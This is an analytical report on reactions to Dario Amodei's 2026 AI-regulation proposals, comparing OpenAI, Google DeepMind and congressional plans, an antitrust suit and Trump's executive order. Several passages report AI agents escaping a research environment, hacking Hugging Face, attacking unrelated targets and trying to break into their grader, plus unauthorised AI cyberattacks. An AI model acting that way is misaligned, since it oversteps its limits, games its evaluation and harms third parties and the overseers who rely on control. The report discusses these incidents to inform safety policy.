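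Fortune's headline describes Amodei as "admitting" to the crisis of trust, but he used the phrase to explain why he was not to blame. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) also focused on public opinion and mentioned his support for a FINRA-like regulator in only part of one sentence. Readers of either headline could easily have missed that half of the reply was about how to regulate AI.

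Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, collected several polls on public opinion of AI. More than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise in one year, and that trust in how businesses use AI had fallen after two years of gains. Gallup's findings are awkward for Amodei because decades-old distrust can't by itself explain why opinion got worse in the past year. But the polls don't show that his warnings caused the change, since people also read about job losses and data centres, and many use AI themselves.

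Gioino thinks Amodei should learn from airlines, which keep safety out of their advertising. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, they already avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security. After a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people, the whole industry stopped using the word "safe", according to the security expert Glen Winn. Gioino contrasts this with an Anthropic television advertisement that Sam Altman said he thought was satire. It opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones.

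This is good advice for television advertisements, but it is less useful to someone asking for a law. An airline can avoid mentioning crashes partly because passengers know the government inspects aircraft. Amodei wants that kind of inspection for AI, and he could hardly persuade Congress to create it without describing what might go wrong.

Amodei's warnings about jobs are a better example for his critics. He predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Ma notes that he has since toned this down and called AI a multiplier of people's output. Making a frightening forecast and later softening it probably damages trust more than warning about software flaws that engineers can confirm.

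### Sacks's "DMV for AI"

Sacks answered on 17 August in a nine-point thread. He accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, saying critics opposed only rules that an industry uses to protect itself, not all regulation. He cited George Stigler's theory of regulation, stressing that industries are organised and well funded while the public is neither. He wrote that Anthropic understood this well, since it had hired several of President Biden's AI officials, built a large government-affairs team and assembled a network of like-minded groups to push its preferred rules. These efforts, like Anthropic's spending on lobbying and elections, show that it has the means to influence a regulator. Whether it would use that influence against competitors depends on the terms of the law.

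Sacks called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI". In many American states, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses drivers and registers cars, and 高 explained to Chinese readers that it stands for red tape and endless queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize".

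This is a fair summary of Amodei's view of the most dangerous models but not of his view of open models in general. In late July he had called less capable open models "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and denied ever wanting to ban open models. But he disputed the claim that they necessarily make AI safer, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported.

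Yann LeCun joined in, arguing that society needs AI systems with a variety of values, just as it needs a variety of news media. Baker said the debate was settled because almost every major company except Anthropic had signed a letter supporting open models. But some of those companies also have commercial interests, since they sell chips or give models away to attract customers.

According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks said on All-In the following week that a FINRA-style body would really be a government agency that approved models before release, and that FINRA itself mainly protects big banks from start-ups. He wanted companies to coordinate on safety openly, through published papers, conferences and technical standards, and thought existing liability law already gave them reason to be careful. In mid-September he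 told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

### Kahn's defence of safety rules

In his Fortune column of 18 August, Kahn agreed with Amodei that Silicon Valley was presenting a false choice, and argued that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. He repeated computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he noted that California's new law had made this less true. He wrote that big restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with food safety laws. He made the same argument about the car industry, and thought regulation was not the main reason it is concentrated.

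Kahn shows that safety rules need not destroy an industry, which answers the claim that any AI regulator would cripple American technology. He is less convincing about market concentration. A city has room for thousands of restaurants because each can serve a single neighbourhood, but only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. An extra cost that hardly changes the number of restaurants could still discourage the next serious competitor to Anthropic.

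Kahn pointed out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. That hardly answers Sacks's worry about delays before release. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a better example because they require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although those checks are largely about political content.

Kahn also noted that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. This is good evidence that safety rules and national strength can go together. But the government kept nuclear material under tight control, which is the kind of concentration Baker fears for AI.

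### Do aircraft, medicines and cars make good comparisons?

In June, Amodei grouped AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, but the United States regulates these products in different ways.

| | Who tests | Government approval before sale? | If a danger appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | manufacturer, under FAA supervision | yes | FAA can ground the aircraft |
| Medicines | manufacturer, through clinical trials | yes | regulator can withdraw approval |
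| Cars | manufacturer | no, the company certifies its own design | government can order a recall |
| Frontier models under Anthropic's framework | developer, then an independent evaluator | no | agency can seek fines, a ban on new releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models in use |

Despite Amodei's emphasis on the FAA, the framework most resembles the way cars are regulated. A developer would not have to wait for a certificate, so the queue Sacks described would not form under the framework as written. It could form under the pre-deployment testing that Amodei praised in August, if the testers had too few staff or no deadline. The DMV is an odd comparison for either the framework or the testing, because it doesn't approve new car designs.

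Aviation supports Amodei's general point that companies can build complicated and dangerous machines under close supervision. But aircraft engineers have a century of crashes to learn from and know fairly well what to measure. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that escape human control, so an evaluator could follow every step correctly and still miss the danger.

AI models are also developed faster than airliners. Certifying a new airliner usually takes years, while Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. A test that took a year would be useless if the developer had already replaced the model.

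Medicines have a narrower purpose than AI models. A drug company tests a treatment for a particular illness in a defined group of patients. People might use the same AI model to write a school timetable and to look for flaws in a bank's software, and no trial could cover everything they might try.

An AI model may do harm before it is released, unlike an aircraft in a hangar. Kahn's newsletter reported that in July some of OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent this. The incident is a good argument for the part of Anthropic's framework that covers models companies use only internally, which has no close parallel in the licensing of cars or drivers.

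Other people reject safety-regulated products as a model for AI altogether. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compared AI to railways, electricity and the internet, because these changed who could take part in the economy. His comparison still leaves room for regulation, since American governments have long regulated railways and electricity companies, often to make them serve customers on fair terms. For AI, that might mean requiring frontier companies to sell access to everyone on equal terms. Amodei talks about constraining those companies, but he neither rules out such a requirement nor develops the idea.

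### Facts, trust and power

More evidence could settle some of these disputes. A named witness could confirm the remark about the only private company, and surveys could test whether people trust AI less after hearing Amodei's warnings. If the government starts testing models, the resulting release delays can be measured. It will also become clear over time whether open models can keep up with frontier models, which matters more to the argument than anything Amodei may have said in private.

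Evidence will do less to settle how far to trust the government. Amodei's comparison with courts depends on a regulator applying the same rules to everyone, but the June export order was an unexplained letter to one company. Sacks could cite that as a reason not to give officials more power if he hadn't defended the order at the time. He prefers to rely on developers and liability law, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people.

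The disagreement about who should hold power would remain even if everyone trusted the regulator. Most AI models don't force the choice Baker describes, because a law can restrict only the most dangerous ones. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon does force it. Either anyone can download the model, or someone has to decide who may use it, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Amodei would put that decision under rules and outside review, but a small number of people would still make it. People who mainly fear malicious users will probably accept this, but those who mainly fear an abusive government or company may not.

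## How did rival AI companies respond?

Searches covering June and July 2026 found no public reply to the June essay from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or Nvidia. Amazon's chief executive warned officials about Fable 5 the week of the essay, but his concern was a jailbreak, not Amodei's proposed law.

OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind published their own regulatory plans that summer. Like Amodei, both wanted compulsory testing, but they disagreed on whether a failed test should stop a release.

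### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, eight days before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a response to the essay. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) asked Congress to require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Khan (2026), in a close reading of the plan also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Altman met congressional leaders that same week.

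In one respect this is stricter than Anthropic's framework, which doesn't require developers to wait for anyone before releasing a finished model. But OpenAI wanted CAISI to test models and recommend fixes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them.

Suppose CAISI found that a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, and the developer disagreed. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could publish the finding and release the model anyway. OpenAI opposed any blanket protection from liability, so lawsuits as well as bad publicity might deter the developer, but neither could stop a company determined to go ahead. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have grounds to seek a ban if an independent evaluator reached the same conclusion.

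OpenAI also wanted a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would prevent the long queues that David Sacks later predicted, but it would let Congress undo the requirement by underfunding CAISI.

OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic would also accept some federal preemption, but only if the federal regime were as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. OpenAI's plan would probably not meet that condition because it includes no blocking power.

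By the end of the year, Amodei had moved further from OpenAI's June position. In his essay of 30 November, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz, 2026, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The plan proposed the FINRA-style body that Amodei endorsed a month later. Hassabis published it under his own name, so it isn't necessarily Google's official position.

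Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Several reporters wrongly thought Anthropic's framework included this requirement. Hassabis's plan would therefore start out weaker than Anthropic's but could become stricter, though he set no date for making the tests mandatory.

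The two plans also cover different companies. Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of regularly updated benchmarks, whether the models were open or closed and regardless of country. A start-up with little revenue would have to submit its model if it scored high enough, whereas Anthropic's plan would exempt it. A rich company with a mediocre model would have no obligations under Hassabis's plan.

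| | Compulsory testing | Power to block | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | yes, by an independent evaluator | possible, after a listed violation | only for a federal law as strong as its strongest measures |
| OpenAI's plan | yes, by CAISI before release, once it is ready | no | yes, for state laws on the same risks |
| Hassabis's plan | voluntary at first, compulsory later | yes, once testing is compulsory | not mentioned |

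The June essay probably didn't prompt Hassabis's call for a U.S.-led AI watchdog. He had spent months briefing officials and other AI companies, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and he described the government's treatment of Fable and Mythos as "a bit of a wake-up call". OpenAI had its own reason to want clear rules by then, because it had agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners.

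Executives at other companies praised Hassabis's proposal more readily than Amodei's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, both endorsed Hassabis's idea of an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary tests, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman and Musk also praised it. Such a body is easier for a company to welcome than a federal agency, and this praise does not show what Nadella or Musk thought of the agency. Searches found no plan from Microsoft, xAI or Nvidia that took a position on all three points in the table.

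Altman had made a separate proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. He wanted a US-led international forum that would set standards and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He based the idea partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. SiliconANGLE objected that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, while AI companies train their models inside data centres where outsiders see very little.

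### Meta and the open-weight letter

On 28 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future run by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Gavin Baker made a similar case against Amodei in August. Zuckerberg's argument leaves open whether he would accept compulsory tests, because a company can want everyone to have AI and still agree to test it first.

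Supporters of open-weight models had published an industry letter a few days earlier, which Anthropic did not sign. The letter described open models as part of a long tradition of building on other people's technology. According to Willison, Anthropic replied three days later, denying that it wanted a ban and calling for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. The exchange was about whether open models are good for the world, not how evaluators should test them.

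### Had Anthropic's peers come round?

In the June essay, Amodei wrote that it was encouraging "to see our peers come around" to positions Anthropic had held for several years, but he did not name any companies. The positions he had just listed were transparency legislation, export controls on chips and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs.

The claim is largely right for OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) supported all three state transparency laws in its policy agenda of 3 June, and asked for stronger export controls with fewer loopholes in its plan of 2 June. There is much less evidence for other companies. Hassabis published his plan five weeks after the essay, and Zuckerberg's July statement was about access to AI.

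The claim can't apply to the power to block models, since Anthropic had only just come to support that power. OpenAI had moved the other way. Altman favoured government licences for powerful models in 2023, but by June 2026 OpenAI wanted government testers to have no veto.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 16 July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis basically agreed on a rough framework. They did agree on independent testing of a small class of very powerful models. Axios also wrote that all three wanted bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems, and national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. But OpenAI had ruled out giving CAISI the power to limit access, and Anthropic supported replacing state rules with national ones only on conditions.

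Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made a more careful claim. He wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI" agreed that third parties should test AI systems and that the results should inform policy. "Everyone" somewhat overstates the agreement, but the companies had come much closer to endorsing testing than to endorsing government power to stop a release.

### The September call to slow down

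On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a new request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask them to stop training models.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, though the July attack itself did little economic damage.

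He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, which Fudan University's researchers had treated as a sign of opportunism. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and that studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers would now know what to do with an extra year or two.

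His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives independent evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

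The industry had been moving in this direction since July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. They signed as individuals, but the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company.

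The Hugging Face attack had shaken Altman too. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training in response, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soon afterwards, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

### What Altman and Musk agreed to

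By September, Altman had dropped the "may". On the day of the essay, he wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He called the embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He attached no conditions, but didn't say how much OpenAI would slow down or when. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports, though, that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

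Musk responded, "Dario is right", which the Irish Examiner used as a headline (Bates, 2026). He also repeated his old warning that AI with human-level general abilities is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons, but neither statement commits his company to anything.

These replies do not amount to support for the June proposals. Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a new model every week if it met its testing and reporting duties, and a company that released only one model a year could still oppose giving the government power to block a release. Altman's post did not withdraw OpenAI's objection to that power, and Musk did not mention testing laws.

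Altman moved closer to Amodei on outside scrutiny. In June, OpenAI had proposed yearly audits and periodic technical assessments. Evaluators with an employee's access would see much more. But the promise was voluntary, so OpenAI could withdraw it at any time. Amodei wanted governments to require the evaluators at every frontier company, and Karpf objected that such monitoring doesn't work without the force of law.

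### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was then called, in federal court in California. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

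The plaintiffs say the companies did most of their coordinating on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They say the coordination began with the July statement, whose signatories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

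Amodei had anticipated in the essay that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging", and he wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" or for legislation before starting work. In June, OpenAI had itself asked policymakers for legal certainty so that developers could share information about threats and incidents.

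The two men disagree less than it seems. Each company can let in evaluators without consulting its rivals, so that step needs no antitrust waiver. But a joint limit on the speed of progress is an agreement between competitors, the kind antitrust law is meant to police.

The plaintiffs still have to show that such an agreement existed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, showing that competitors behaved alike has not been enough. Three executives praising an essay on the same day looks more like a shared opinion than a deal, especially since none of them named a speed or a date. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because its signatories were asking the government to act, which the plaintiffs say they accept. If the plaintiffs could find private talks about how far to slow down, those would be much more damaging.

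Amodei's June call for binding regulation doesn't raise the same legal difficulty, because American courts have long protected companies that lobby for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors.

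## How did governments and legislators respond?

A few searches found no White House official, member of Congress or state legislator who replied to the June essay by name, though some may have. But by mid-September, members of Congress from both parties had proposed Amodei's two main requests, independent testing of frontier models and a government power to stop dangerous ones. None had become law by early December, and President Trump still opposed strong regulation.

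### Trump's executive order of 2 June

Trump signed his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, eight days before Amodei's essay appeared. In its first section, he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the order is about cyber defence. Trump gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws, and told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

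Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to help decide which new models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, like the one Anthropic arranged for Mythos Preview, but not necessarily before a public launch.

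A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The wording provides only that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, "preclearance" or permits, which is narrower than Tech Policy Press' description that both versions explicitly forbid this approach. Congress could still create a licensing system, or an agency could use a different law, as the Commerce Department did with its export order ten days later.

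David Sacks argued against an FDA for AI two days before Amodei asked for a system modelled on the FAA. On 8 June, Sacks told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the race if it tried to have such an agency (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

| | Trump's order | Amodei's June proposal |
|---|---|---|
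| Participation | voluntary | compulsory |
| Models covered | those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | those above the compute and financial thresholds |
| Risks tested | cyberattacks | cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research |
| Testers | NSA and other agencies | the developer, then an independent evaluator |
| Results | shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | published |
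| If a model looks too dangerous | no new power to stop it | fines or a ban on release |

The last row matters most. If the NSA found that a new model could break into banks, the order would give the agency no way to stop the developer from releasing it. The NSA might never find out, because the developer could decline to take part.

The order's threshold is based on what a model can do, which is one advantage over Anthropic's framework. A compute threshold would miss a small, efficient model that was unusually good at hacking. But the order's threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether officials have set it sensibly or applied it fairly.

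The two documents overlap more on defence. The framework that Amodei released with his essay also recommends helping critical infrastructure operators and having a government team track the cyber abilities of frontier models. The administration had therefore already adopted something close to these less publicised recommendations.

Trump and Anthropic also disagreed over state AI laws. On the day Amodei's essay was published, Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Trump had urged Congress to pass a law superseding state AI rules, and that Anthropic would accept such a law only on certain conditions.

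### Officials who spoke about AI but not about the essay

Sacks came closest to giving an official reply, but that was in August, when he was one of Trump's outside advisers, and he was answering Amodei's posts on X. He had made his main accusation on 14 October 2025, while still at the White House, when he said Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). The accusation is good evidence of how the administration saw the company, but it can't be a judgement on the June proposal because it was made months earlier.

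By June it was also unclear who in the White House would have responded to Amodei's call. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Sacks had stepped back from daily work, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, and that influence was moving to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The immediate comments in Congress were about the export order, which members met with scepticism and caution on 16 June, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*. On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They argued that the current approach was creating uncertainty for the industry and for national security (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump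 administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026)). Amodei had also called for rules that would make such decisions predictable, but the senators did not endorse his proposal.

The searches did not cover British, European or Asian officials, so some of them may have replied. General statements from abroad mostly concerned dependence on the United States or control of the technology. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In September a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute responded on 28 September by urging pressure on companies to limit the use of AI to improve AI.

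The June essay's proposals were less new to the European Union than to Washington. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can require providers to restrict or withdraw such a model.

### The House bills of July

Congress was working on a federal law before Amodei published the essay. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for comments on a draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House AI Commission (2026), led by the Democrats Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft the same day, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

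On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill shares several features with Anthropic's framework. Developers would have to disclose information about their most powerful models and let licensed independent verifiers check them. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*).

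The word "imminent" makes this power narrower than the one Anthropic suggested, which would apply to a "significant" risk. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon over several months might pose a significant risk long before the danger was imminent. The bill would also give the power to Lutnick or his successor, and Lutnick's export order is the main example of what Amodei wanted the law to prevent.

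The Obernolte-Franklin bill's duties vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That could soften the sudden jump in obligations for growing companies under Anthropic's framework. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but its narrower emergency power makes it doubtful that the bill is strong enough to meet Anthropic's condition for preemption.

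The essay's influence on the bill is hard to judge. On 10 June, Anthropic said the blocking power it wanted went beyond existing proposals in Congress. If those proposals included the draft bill published six days earlier, Obernolte and Trahan added the emergency power later. By then they could have read the essay, but they had also seen the export order and the news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment.

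The OpenAI incident is a more likely reason for another bill introduced on the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Open-weight developers could not do this for copies that other people had downloaded, so without an exception the bill would be harder on them than Anthropic's framework is.

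### A Senate draft with a blocking power

In June, Axios wrote that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Three months later, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that included one of those ideas, letting the government stop the release of certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

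The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This differs from Anthropic's approach in that a duty to publish a report is easy to check, whereas a court would have to decide whether a developer had been careful enough, perhaps after the harm had occurred.

A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. This would protect developers less than court approval beforehand, which Anthropic presented as an option, but it would let the government act faster in an emergency.

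The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats but not loss of control, one of Amodei's four risks. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Stan's account rests on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed person, so the final terms could have been quite different.

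Reuters published its report on 11 September, the day before Amodei called for slower AI development, so that call did not prompt the talks.

### Sanders and Casar's ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thought regulation of this kind was too weak. On 10 August he wrote to Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words. Pause AI development" (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). His letter cited the news that AI had been used to create new viruses and OpenAI's loss of control of a model in July (Sanders, 2026).

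Amodei had asked for a law in June and had never promised that Anthropic would stop by itself. "Stand by your words" is a fair challenge to executives who warn about their own products, but it blurs the difference between the two.

On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and again demanded a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, introduced the bill as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason warned in its headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If the list of precursors is as broad as Reason thinks,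 the bill would affect products that people already use.

Amodei's June proposal would let a company release any model that met the safety requirements, however intelligent it was, while Sanders's ban on superintelligence would apply even to a model that passed. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could reliably test a system much more intelligent than its testers. The ban would not depend on such a test, but it would rule out whatever a safe superintelligence could do for medicine or science.

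Casar took a more limited position in November, telling Reason that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Later that month, Amodei proposed limits on recursive self-improvement.

### What Trump said in the autumn

Trump's public remarks in these months were about AI in general, not about the June essay.

The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Amodei had published his call to slow down two days earlier. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

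Trump's language about the risks changed a great deal between September and November, but his policy changed much less. The June order was already the kind of guardrail he described, since it let officials examine models without forcing companies to submit them. The term "robust regulation" is vague, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes a system of compulsory tests, fines and bans.

Trump's administration had nevertheless shown in June that it would stop a company's models when it wanted to, so his objection was not to government control as such. He seems to have been more willing to let officials act case by case than to accept permanent rules, which is almost the reverse of what Amodei wanted.

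### The Democrats after the midterms

In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Within days of the election they were planning many bills on AI and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The bills would require independent testing of advanced systems and also cover consumer protection and companies' liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

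The Associated Press reported on 20 November that one senator wanted a select committee on AI, while the senator's party was still debating the best way for its senators to act quickly (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026).

AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, published a plan on 23 November. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, stronger export controls and a joint committee of both chambers. Amodei had asked for the evaluations and export controls in June, but his list of regulatory measures did not include liability. Van Hollen also wrote that the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how AI is governed.

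By 4 December, Democrats were arguing that AI's rapid growth demanded action, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). The article opened by describing how AI had gone from helping with research to carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. These attacks, like the OpenAI incident behind the Kill Switch Act, probably did more than any essay to make AI regulation urgent for legislators.

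### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published a new essay on 30 November with five principles for AI legislation. Two have no equivalent in the June proposal, and the other three go further than it did.

| November principle | June proposal |
|---|---|
| risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally; disclosure of serious incidents | risk report every six months; most incidents reported within 15 days |
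| mandatory testing, with a power to block releases and also training and internal use | mandatory testing, with a power to block releases and, in extreme cases, limit models in use |
| evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access | evaluators who see unredacted reports and the most capable models |
| a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement | none |
| limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | none |

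The power to stop training and internal use would cover cases like the July attack on Hugging Face, which requiring approval before release could not have prevented. Amodei also asked for a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that describes the export order well.

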